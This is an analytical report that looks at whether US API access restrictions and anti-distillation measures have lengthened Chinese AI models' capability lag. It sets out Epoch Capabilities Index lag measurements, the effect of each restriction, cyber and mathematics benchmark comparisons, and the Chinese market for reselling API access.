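# Have API access restrictions lengthened Chinese AI capability lags?

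## What the restrictions are and how a capability lag is measured

API access restrictions are limits that AI companies set on who may query their models and what the models reveal in reply. An API (application programming interface) is the paid channel that a developer's software uses to send questions to a model and receive answers. Since 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading US developers, have tightened access in several steps, partly to stop Chinese companies from training their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. Chinese models' lag behind the best US models has both grown and shrunk since 2024. The first direct reports that anti-distillation measures delayed a Chinese developer appeared in November 2026, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and they rely on anonymous sources.

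### Distillation and the four restrictions

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Suppose a company has 10,000 hard mathematics problems with known final answers but no worked solutions. It sends each problem to the teacher through the API, discards the replies that end in a wrong answer, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. The student learns the steps as well as the answers, and can then do better on new problems. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this openly in January 2025 with its own model, R1, as the teacher. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the resulting student, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 32B further trained on R1's outputs. The dispute is about distillation from US companies' models.

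Distillation appeals to developers short of chips mainly because it saves chip time. Without a teacher model, the student model has to find good solutions by trial and error, and every attempt uses chip time. If the student solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts, each usable solution takes about a hundred attempts. A teacher that succeeds half the time supplies one in about two queries, which run on someone else's chips. If distillation works, it therefore also weakens US chip controls. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, describes the practice as a way to offset tightening US limits on chip supply.

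The restrictions, in order of date:

- July 2024: OpenAI blocks API traffic from China.
- September 2024: OpenAI launches its first reasoning models and hides their raw reasoning traces (the full text a model writes while working towards an answer), showing users a summary instead.
- April 2025: OpenAI introduces organization verification, an identity check for API customers.
- September 2025: Anthropic adopts its ownership rule, which bars any customer in which owners from unsupported regions such as China hold more than 50%.

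The China block, the identity check and the ownership rule limit who can query the model. Hiding the raw trace limits what every customer receives, including a Chinese developer who has already gained access. In the mathematics example, that developer would still collect correct answers but miss much of the working.

### The lag, the score gap and the index behind them

The capability lag is the time since a US model first scored about as high as the best Chinese model does now. It is backward-looking, so anyone can calculate it from scores and release dates. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's best US score. The score gap is the difference in index points between the two countries' best models on a given date.

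These can come far apart. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put the backward-looking lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months and the forward-looking one at about 11. The larger figure runs from April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, to March 2027, when the trend line for Chinese models reaches that model's estimated score. (Counted from Kimi K3's own release, the wait is a little under eight months.)

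Most of the lag figures in this debate come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it stops being useful once the best models score near 100% on it. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B can be used to put all three tests on the same scale.

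Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty and a slope, and each model gets one, its ability. The formula linking them, as Epoch AI gives it, is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m-D_b]\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b[C_m-D_b]}}$$

The formula subtracts the difficulty of benchmark *b* ($D_b$) from the ability of model *m* ($C_m$, its ECI score), multiplies the difference by the benchmark's slope ($\alpha_b$), and converts the result to a score between 0 and 100% with an S-shaped curve ($\sigma$). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

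The slope sets how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose ability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The fitting procedure estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores, with a range of plausible values for each. It does not use release dates, companies or countries, so no lag is built into the fit. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In principle, a ten-point difference represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

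*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, explicitly bases it on the assumption that one number can capture a model's ability. This is a simplification, because a Chinese model could catch up in programming and still trail on the ECI.

Measuring a lag from scores requires a rule for when two models count as level. For each day, Epoch AI's US–China comparison takes the best Chinese score, finds the last time the leading US model scored the same or lower, and counts the time since. Scores within one ECI point of each other count as the same. The lag is therefore counted from when the leading US model scores more than a point above the Chinese one, which can be somewhat later than when a US model first matched it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scores 153.55. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came within a point of that on 18 November 2025 and remained the US leader until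 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it on 11 December. Epoch's rule counts the lag from 11 December, 23 days later than a rule based on the first match would.

Old scores also change, because Epoch AI refits every score when it adds new results. An earlier Epoch AI table had Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 145.05 and OpenAI's o3 at 146.76, too far apart to count as level under the one-point rule. In the Epoch AI data of 1 September 2026, the scores are 146.11 and 147.06, a difference of 0.95, so the two models count as level. The revision cuts Kimi K2 Thinking's lag on its release day (6 November 2025) from 6.7 months to 4.9.

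How close a model must come to count as caught up matters about as much. In a 2026 comparison of closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better, and found an average lag of four months. The lag would have been six months if Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score.

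The other main scale comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests Chinese models. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fits an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, with no slope, so the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. It weights five domains equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A 200-point increase in ability always multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three. The effect of an ECI point varies because benchmark slopes differ. Five ECI points multiply the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI.

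CAISI also fits trend lines through the frontier models, whereas the one-point rule compares individual releases. Trend lines reduce the effect of chance differences in release timing, which is why scaling01 prefers them, while conceding that they mask breaks in trend. That is a serious drawback here, because a successful restriction should cause a break in trend.

The choice of tests can change the measured lag more than any of these factors. On benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On the suite CAISI had committed to in advance, which includes non-public tests, it performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* reports a similar difference for open-weight models generally, with a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

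A model's lag on a single skill can also differ from its average lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of software exploit in 41 tasks, while the strongest US models achieved it in 20 on average. Yet scaling01 found the same model only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which leans towards agent work and short programming problems. Comparing the lag before and after a restriction therefore requires using the same scale for both.

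### From points to months

The best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a 5-point gap equals about 4.3 months (5 ÷ 14 × 12).

How many months a score gap represents depends on how fast the frontier is improving. Models that did not reason at length before answering had improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace the same 5-point gap is a lag of ten months. A constant score gap would therefore become a much shorter lag when the frontier sped up. The faster trend begins with the OpenAI models of September 2024, whose raw reasoning OpenAI hid, so any effect of hiding it on the lag is hard to separate from the effect of faster progress.

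There is a more mechanical complication. Between Chinese releases the best Chinese score stands still, while the day on which US models passed it recedes by one day every day. The lag grows at the same rate. When a better Chinese model appears, it matches a more recent US model and the lag drops at once. Plotted over time, this gives a sawtooth. Applying the one-point rule to the September 2026 scores from Epoch AI gives the following for the middle of 2026:

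| Date | Best Chinese model | Best US model | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.00) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.71) | 10.71 | 5.9 months |
| 19 May | Qwen3.7-Max (153.55) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.71) | 8.16 | 5.2 months |
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max (153.55) | Claude Fable 5 (162.48) | 8.93 | 7.1 months |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 (157.33) | Claude Fable 5 (162.48) | 5.15 | 4.4 months |

Chinese developers appeared to be falling behind on 15 July but catching up a day later. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June widened the score gap but did not change the lag, which kept growing by one day each day.

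The measured lag also drops in coarse steps. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.22 points above Kimi K3, just outside the tolerance. If Kimi K3 had scored 0.22 points higher, the two would have counted as level and the lag would have been 2.8 months instead of 4.4. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.74 to 159.70, so a 0.22-point difference is far too small to be meaningful.

A fair comparison uses the lag on release days only, or the average lag over every day in a long period. Even then, a delay takes time to show. The Business Times puts Moonshot's usual interval between major releases at six months, and in the first weeks after a flagship misses its date, the growth in the lag looks the same as the normal increase between releases.

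### Growth, timing and cause

Showing that the lag grew takes only two measurements on the same scale, but the sawtooth alone can produce an increase if the second measurement falls late in a release cycle. Showing that the lag grew after a restriction also requires knowing the restriction's date and allowing for the months between a developer losing access and releasing the first model it trained without that access, because a model released a week after a ban is almost no evidence of the ban's effect.

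The claim that the lag grew *because of* a restriction is much harder to support. It requires a comparison with the lag that would have appeared had the company left access alone, which nobody can observe. The lag can also lengthen or shorten with a change in the pace of US progress or in any other source of Chinese capability. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides these sources into homegrown ones (domestic computing power, talent and data) and ones derived from the US (distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the help that US models give to Chinese researchers). The closest thing to direct evidence is a November 2026 account, reported by The Business Times, in which safeguards against distillation were only part of the reason for a delayed flagship model at the Chinese company Z.ai.

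A restriction can also work while the lag is shrinking. If Chinese developers would have cut the lag by three months with open access but cut it by only one month without it, the restriction left the lag two months longer than it would otherwise have been.

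## The measured lag before and after each restriction

In the first half of 2024, before any of the four restrictions, Chinese models trailed the US frontier by an average of 11.1 months on the ECI. The average lag fell to 3.0 months in the year from September 2024, then rose to 5.9 months in the year from September 2025, when Anthropic adopted its ownership rule. Each average covers every day of its period, with the lag measured using the one-point rule and Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026. The recent increase is much smaller under another reasonable way of counting, and by some other measures Chinese models were catching up over the same months.

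### The published series

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to early 2026, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The maximum came before the restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model scored within a point of it for more than a year. On the September 2026 scores, the lag peaked at 14.8 months on 6 June 2024, the day before Alibaba released Qwen2-72B and about a month before OpenAI blocked traffic from China. An average that includes this period is a poor baseline for judging the restrictions, because almost any later lag looks short by comparison.

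Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models, the best of which have lately been mostly Chinese. In October 2025 it estimated that they trailed the best models by three months on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put the figure at four months for the period since January 2026. The average score gap went from about seven points to eight, but the two gaps were measured on different versions of the scale. Epoch AI compared the seven-point gap to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which is only 2.9 points in the September 2026 scores. It compared the eight-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is 8.7 points in the same scores. On a consistent scale, the open-weight gap may have widened by much more than one point.

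CAISI's figure for spring 2026 is longer, about eight months. It applies to DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by then, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The lag for this model is similar on the ECI, where it scored 149.24, level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8.5 months earlier. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher on the ECI. Its 151.00 matched GPT-5 Pro, which is two months newer than GPT-5. Measuring from DeepSeek's flagship alone therefore overstates the national lag on the ECI by about two months.

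*Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a reprint of CAISI's results, reports a widening lag. The ECI supports that for the spring of 2026. The score gap rose from 5.2 points at the start of September 2025 to 10.7 in late April 2026, but had halved by mid-July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

Other published series show the gap narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, measures it as a percentage of performance. The gap averaged 10% to 15% in the year before May 2026, then fell to 9% that month and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

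A percentage gap can shrink without any catching up, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. For example, the ECI formula predicts ARC-AGI puzzle scores of 47% for the best Chinese model of 1 September 2025 and 72% for the best US one, which was 5.2 ECI points ahead. A year later the best US model was still 5.2 ECI points ahead, but the predicted scores were 92% and 97%, so the gap on the test had shrunk from 25 percentage points to five. This effect is smaller on a benchmark that keeps adding harder questions, so the shrinking percentage gaps may also reflect some real catching up.

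### Each restriction on one set of scores

All scores in the table below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. For each restriction, the table shows the lag on the first day of the month the company acted, just before the change, and then six and twelve months later.

It also gives two versions of the lag. The short count follows the one-point rule and starts when a US model first scored more than a point above the best Chinese model. The long count starts earlier, with the release of the last US leader that the Chinese model had matched to within a point. The US frontier passed the Chinese model's level between those two releases, so the lag lies between the two counts. The last two columns show, in brackets, the US model from which each count starts.

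| Restriction | Date | Best Chinese model | Best US model | Score gap | Short count, months | Long count, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's China block (July 2024) | 1 Jul 2024 | Qwen2-72B (125.34) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00) | 4.66 | 4.0 (Claude 3 Opus) | 15.6 (GPT-4) |
| | 1 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 (133.12) | o1 (142.67) | 9.55 | 3.6 (o1-mini) | 6.4 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| | 1 Jul 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May version (141.97) | o3-pro (147.51) | 5.54 | 3.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6.4 (o1) |
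| Hidden raw reasoning (September 2024) | 1 Sep 2024 | Qwen2-72B (125.34) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00) | 4.66 | 6.1 (Claude 3 Opus) | 17.6 (GPT-4) |
| | 1 Mar 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.72) | o1 (142.67) | 2.95 | 2.4 (o1) | 5.6 (o1-mini) |
| | 1 Sep 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.77) | GPT-5 (150.00) | 5.23 | 4.5 (o3) | 5.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Organization verification (April 2025) | 1 Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.72) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.63) | 4.91 | 3.4 (o1) | 6.6 (o1-mini) |
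| | 1 Oct 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (144.99) | GPT-5 (150.00) | 5.01 | 5.5 (o3) | 6.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| | 1 Apr 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus (149.37) | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) | 9.18 | 4.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5.8 (GPT-5 Pro) |
| Anthropic's ownership rule (September 2025) | 1 Sep 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.77) | GPT-5 (150.00) | 5.23 | 4.5 (o3) | 5.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| | 1 Mar 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22) | 8.00 | 6.8 (GPT-5) | 8.7 (o3-pro) |
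| | 1 Sep 2026 | Kimi K3 (157.33) | Claude Fable 5 (162.48) | 5.15 | 5.9 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 6.8 (GPT-5.3 Codex) |

The lag was shorter by both counts a year after the China block, and again a year after OpenAI hid its reasoning traces. The starting values are too uncertain to say how much shorter. Qwen2-72B scored 0.85 points below GPT-4, just close enough to count as matching it. If it had scored 0.16 points lower, the short count for 1 July 2024 would have been 15.6 months instead of 4.0, and the 90% interval for its score is about seven points wide.

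For organization verification the two counts disagree. The short count rose from 3.4 months to 4.4 over the year, and the long count fell from 6.6 to 5.8. The final reading is also lucky for the Chinese side, since Alibaba had released Qwen 3.6 Plus the day before. On 30 March 2026 the short count stood at 7.7 months and the long count at 9.6. (That year also includes seven months of Anthropic's ownership rule, so the later reading could not isolate OpenAI's check even if it were precise.)

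Only the ownership rule was followed by a longer lag on both counts, at six months and at twelve. The six-month figure depends on a small difference in scores. If Kimi K2.5 had scored 0.8 points higher, which is well within its 90% interval, it would have counted as level with GPT-5, and the short count on 1 March 2026 would have been 4.8 months, almost the same as before the rule.

Averaging the lag over every day keeps the result from depending on which date is chosen. From the year before 1 September 2025 to the year after it, the average short count rose from 3.0 to 5.9 months and the average long count from 6.3 to 7.2 months, so the lag grew by about one to three months.

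The increase of about three months is probably an overestimate, because the short count is unrealistically low just after a large US advance. On 19 September 2024, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, which came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had released o1-mini a week earlier, so the short count gives a lag of seven days, even though o1-mini was 7.6 points ahead. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 34 days after OpenAI released the full o1, so the short count was 1.1 months. The long count, which starts from o1-mini, was 4.3 months, close to the four-month minimum that Epoch AI published. Low values like these pull down the average for the year before the ownership rule and make the later increase look bigger.

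### Slower Chinese progress or faster US progress

A score gap widens when US models gain more points than Chinese ones. To tell whether US developers sped up or Chinese developers slowed down, each side's gain has to be set against its own gain over the preceding period of the same length. Between consecutive readings, or over the full year, the score gap widened substantially in three stretches of the table:

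| Period | Score gap | US gain (period before) | Chinese gain (period before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to January 2025 | 4.66 to 9.55 | 12.67 (3.81) | 7.78 (8.30) |
| April 2025 to April 2026 | 4.91 to 9.18 | 13.92 (18.12) | 9.65 (22.68) |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 5.23 to 8.00 | 6.22 (7.33) | 3.45 (5.05) |

Faster US progress explains nearly all of the widening in late 2024. Chinese models gained almost as much in the six months after OpenAI blocked China in July 2024 as in the six months before, while the US gain more than tripled as OpenAI's reasoning models arrived. The general speed-up began before any restriction. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score rose 90% faster from April 2024, three months before the block.

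The widening that began in 2025 has a different cause. US models gained fewer points than in the preceding period, but Chinese models slowed more. In the year from April 2025, Chinese models gained less than half as many points as in the year before. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the earlier year started with Chinese models nine points behind and ended just after R1, when they had narrowed the gap a lot in a short time.

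If a restriction slowed Chinese models, the most likely period is the half-year after the ownership rule, when their gain fell from 5.05 points to 3.45. But in the next six months they gained 9.11 points. Releases up to Qwen3.7-Max in May added 5.3 points, and Kimi K3 added 3.8 in July. Over the whole year, Chinese models gained 12.6 points and US models gained 12.5, so the score gap was almost unchanged.

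The lag was longer in September 2026 than in September 2025, even though the score gap was the same, because the US frontier had slowed down. It gained 20 points in the year to September 2025, including the large jump to reasoning models, and 12.5 in the year after. A gap of 5.2 points takes about three months to cover at the earlier pace and about five at the later pace. Over that year, at least, the slowdown can explain the longer lag even if Chinese developers did not weaken relative to US developers.

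### From September to December 2026

The US frontier moved quickly after September 2026. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to US models up to June, predicted a frontier score of about 168 for November, with a 90% prediction interval reaching about 174. Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend.

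Kimi K3 has the highest Chinese score in the September data, at 157.33. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the gap measured against that score was 16.7 points, more than three times the September gap. The lag was 8.2 months on the short count, and it had reached 9.0 months by 5 December.

These lags are upper limits because Chinese developers have released newer models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and any score above Kimi K3's would shorten them. A Chinese model scoring 0.22 points higher than Kimi K3 would count as level with GPT-5.4 Pro and cut the December lag to 7.4 months. The score of 174 also comes from a later fit of the index than the 157.33, and refits can move scores by several points. Claude Opus 4, for example, rose from 138.3 in the October 2025 data to 143.0 in the September 2026 data.

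Like Claude Fable 5 in June, Claude Fable 5.2 widened the score gap without lengthening the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag got longer. If Chinese models keep gaining 12.6 points a year from Kimi K3's level, they will reach 174 in about November 2027, a year after Claude Fable 5.2 did.

Press figures from the autumn cover much the same range. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag for open-weight models. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that a lag of up to nine months might develop.

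### How far behind was Kimi K3?

The measured lag can vary more from one measure to another than it does over time. Within weeks of Kimi K3's release in July 2026, evaluators' estimates ranged from ahead of the best US models to more than seven months behind them.

Kimi K3 did best at building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest US flagships, on the front-end coding ranking run by Arena, an AI evaluation company. On Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier.

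Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks that it chose. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 test vision or agent work, and none tests cyber skills, long documents or advanced mathematics.

Kimi K3 lagged by about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index, whose mix of tests suits it. By the trend lines on the same index, Chinese models as a group were 2.9 months behind. Kimi K3's shorter lag suggests that it was unusually strong for a Chinese release or that Chinese models had just begun to improve faster.

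scaling01's estimate of a 4.4-to-5.3-month lag used a preliminary ECI score of 155.53. Epoch AI's September score is 1.8 points higher, but it gives the same range for the lag on release day. This is because both scores fall between the same two US models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and the range depends only on when those models were released.

The lag was longer on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. In the first results, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. UK AISI and CAISI found no close US comparison on cyber exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5. It completed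 the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most capable publicly released US models.

The spread is so wide that someone who compared the ECI for 2025 with the Artificial Analysis index for July 2026 would conclude that Chinese models had nearly caught up. If they used exploit development as the later measure instead, they would conclude that the models had fallen much further behind.

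### Coding, mathematics and cyber skills

DeepSeek V4 Pro, like Kimi K3, compares better with US models in some skills than in others, according to CAISI results reproduced in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software projects, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5, the best US model tested, scored 81%. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, they scored 32% and 71%. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, on both tests, so GPT-5.5 also led that model by much more in hacking.

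The lag in mathematics has been long since the earliest available data. AIGazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks* summarises FrontierMath results from before Kimi K3. On the hardest tier, one Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2, solved one of the 48 problems, while GPT-5 Pro solved six. Kimi K3 was also at least seven months behind on FrontierMath, so there is no sign that Chinese developers closed the gap during the first half of 2026. There is little sign that it grew either, because "at least seven months" sets no upper limit.

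Epoch AI publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills, but they are unsuited to tracking how the lag in each domain changes over time. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every domain to improve at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores can show that a model is better at mathematics than at other things, or that it made a one-off jump, but not that mathematics as a whole is advancing faster than software engineering.

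Only cyber skills have a usable before-and-after comparison, and there the lag shrank. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months, while those from spring and early summer 2026 trailed by 4 to 7.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks, ranging from novice level to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The seven-month end of the range comes from simulated network attacks, where a model has to plan and carry out many steps in sequence and GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5. AISI treats those results as weaker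 evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and a model may stall from poor planning as well as a lack of hacking skill.

The cyber lag could shrink while Kimi K3 was far behind the best US models because AISI compared Chinese models with older US models that they had matched, while the joint test with CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the newest ones. The cyber capabilities of US models had meanwhile jumped. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* places Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. A jump like that lengthens the lag AISI measures only later, if Chinese developers take longer than usual to match it. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce that jump.

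One early result is favourable to Chinese models. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyber operations, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026 and Kimi K3 did so by the summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A first success doesn't show that a model can succeed consistently, and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that the closed models remain much more reliable on the hardest tasks.

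Open-weight models lag further behind on private tests, which suggests that public benchmarks tend to overstate the abilities of Chinese models. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the ECI understate the gap. New tests weakly support this. On *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work built by Surge AI, which sells training data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts. The best Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, passed 1.6%, and Kimi K3 passed none. However, several US models in that ranking are newer than Kimi K3, and the test can't be used to estimate a lag in months because nearly every score is close to zero.

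Tuning of this kind makes the lag look too short at any given moment, but it would distort a before-and-after comparison only if the amount of tuning changed in between. It may have increased, because a developer that loses access to a teacher model has more reason to train directly on whatever the public tests reward. If so, the ECI would understate a restriction's effect. But AISI ran its own suite of tasks in both years, and the lag on those tasks became shorter after the ownership rule.

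## OpenAI's 2024 block on China and the resale market

OpenAI's block of July 2024 was the first of the four restrictions and probably changed the least in practice. OpenAI had never listed China as a supported country, and people could not open ChatGPT from a Chinese internet address. But for about a year before the block, Chinese developers could often query the API without disguising their location, as Lu reported in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*. The connection failed from time to time, and it was unclear why OpenAI allowed this access.

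### What OpenAI closed and what stayed open

OpenAI warned developers by email. A spokeswoman confirmed the plan on 25 June 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China's Access to Its AI Tools*. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reports that the company set 9 July as the start of stricter blocking, which also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. Until then, OpenAI had rejected requests when it noticed a VPN (a service that disguises a user's location) but had otherwise enforced its limits lightly, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. The developers Lu spoke to saw little new in the block except that OpenAI had made it official. Many already sent their queries through a VPN or an intermediary.

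OpenAI's decision did not bind Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. On the day the news broke, Microsoft's official WeChat account published a guide to moving from OpenAI to Azure. Microsoft confirmed in July that its offer in China had not changed, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*. Some Azure customers told Lu that they had used OpenAI's models to train their own, a practice Microsoft said broke its terms.

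Microsoft closed Azure OpenAI Service to individual developers in mainland China on 21 October 2024 but let companies keep using it, Yicai reported in *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. Blocking companies would have made more sense for preventing distillation, since they are much more likely than individuals to have the chips to train a competing model.

Chinese AI companies treated the block as a sales opportunity. Baidu made its flagship ERNIE model free for the first time. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, offered 150 million free tokens (the word fragments used to measure usage), and Alibaba offered 22 million. Any customers who moved brought revenue and experience to the companies OpenAI was shutting out, which would have shortened the capability lag. The effect was probably small at first, since Lu found developers on social media doubtful that Chinese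 models could immediately replace OpenAI's.

### Why a regional block creates resellers

To use a blocked US model directly, someone in China needs a foreign phone number, an overseas payment card and a VPN. Most of the trouble is in setting up the account, so a reseller can save many customers the effort by setting up a pool of accounts for them to share. Chinese users call such a business a transfer station. It forwards each query to the US company under one of its own accounts and passes the answer back.

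*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which few participants handle every step. Merchants obtain accounts in bulk and sell them to transfer stations, whose customers include individual programmers, companies, app makers and smaller resellers. When a US company bans one operator, that operator's suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can appear within hours.

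Resold access costs less than the official price, even though bans usually make a product more expensive. Qian found a typical rate of one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens and put the usual discount at 70–90%. The ten cheapest relays tracked in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) had median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60).

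Resellers can offer a discount because they collect free trial credit, split flat-rate subscriptions among many users and sometimes buy accounts opened with stolen cards. Some secretly substitute a cheaper model, and some may sell their customers' queries and answers as training data. The discount has little to do with the block. These prices date from 2026 and mostly concern Anthropic's models, but Lu noted in 2024 that using an intermediary was already generally cheaper than paying for a VPN and one's own OpenAI account.

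Price hardly matters to a large developer. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 6.4 billion tokens of examples, according to an Epoch AI estimate in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the think tank CNAS. At GPT-5's official price of $10 per million output tokens, that much text would cost $64,000. A buyer who discarded nine in ten answers would pay $640,000 for the output, compared with a reported training cost of roughly $6 million for R1. A block could slow such a company by limiting how much it can extract, interrupting its access or leaving it with worse data, but probably not by raising the price.

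### Who the customers are

Most resale customers appear to want a US model for ordinary work. Qian lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, engineers and academics in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Large developers may be customers too. According to CNAS, CloseAI, a big reseller, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, but companies of that size have many programmers who would use a US model for everyday coding.

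The size of the market is therefore a poor measure of distillation. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. Team Cymru also measured the traffic from 17 relays that connected directly to Anthropic's API. These relays sent about 81 GB and received about 1.4 GB, a ratio of 58 to 1.

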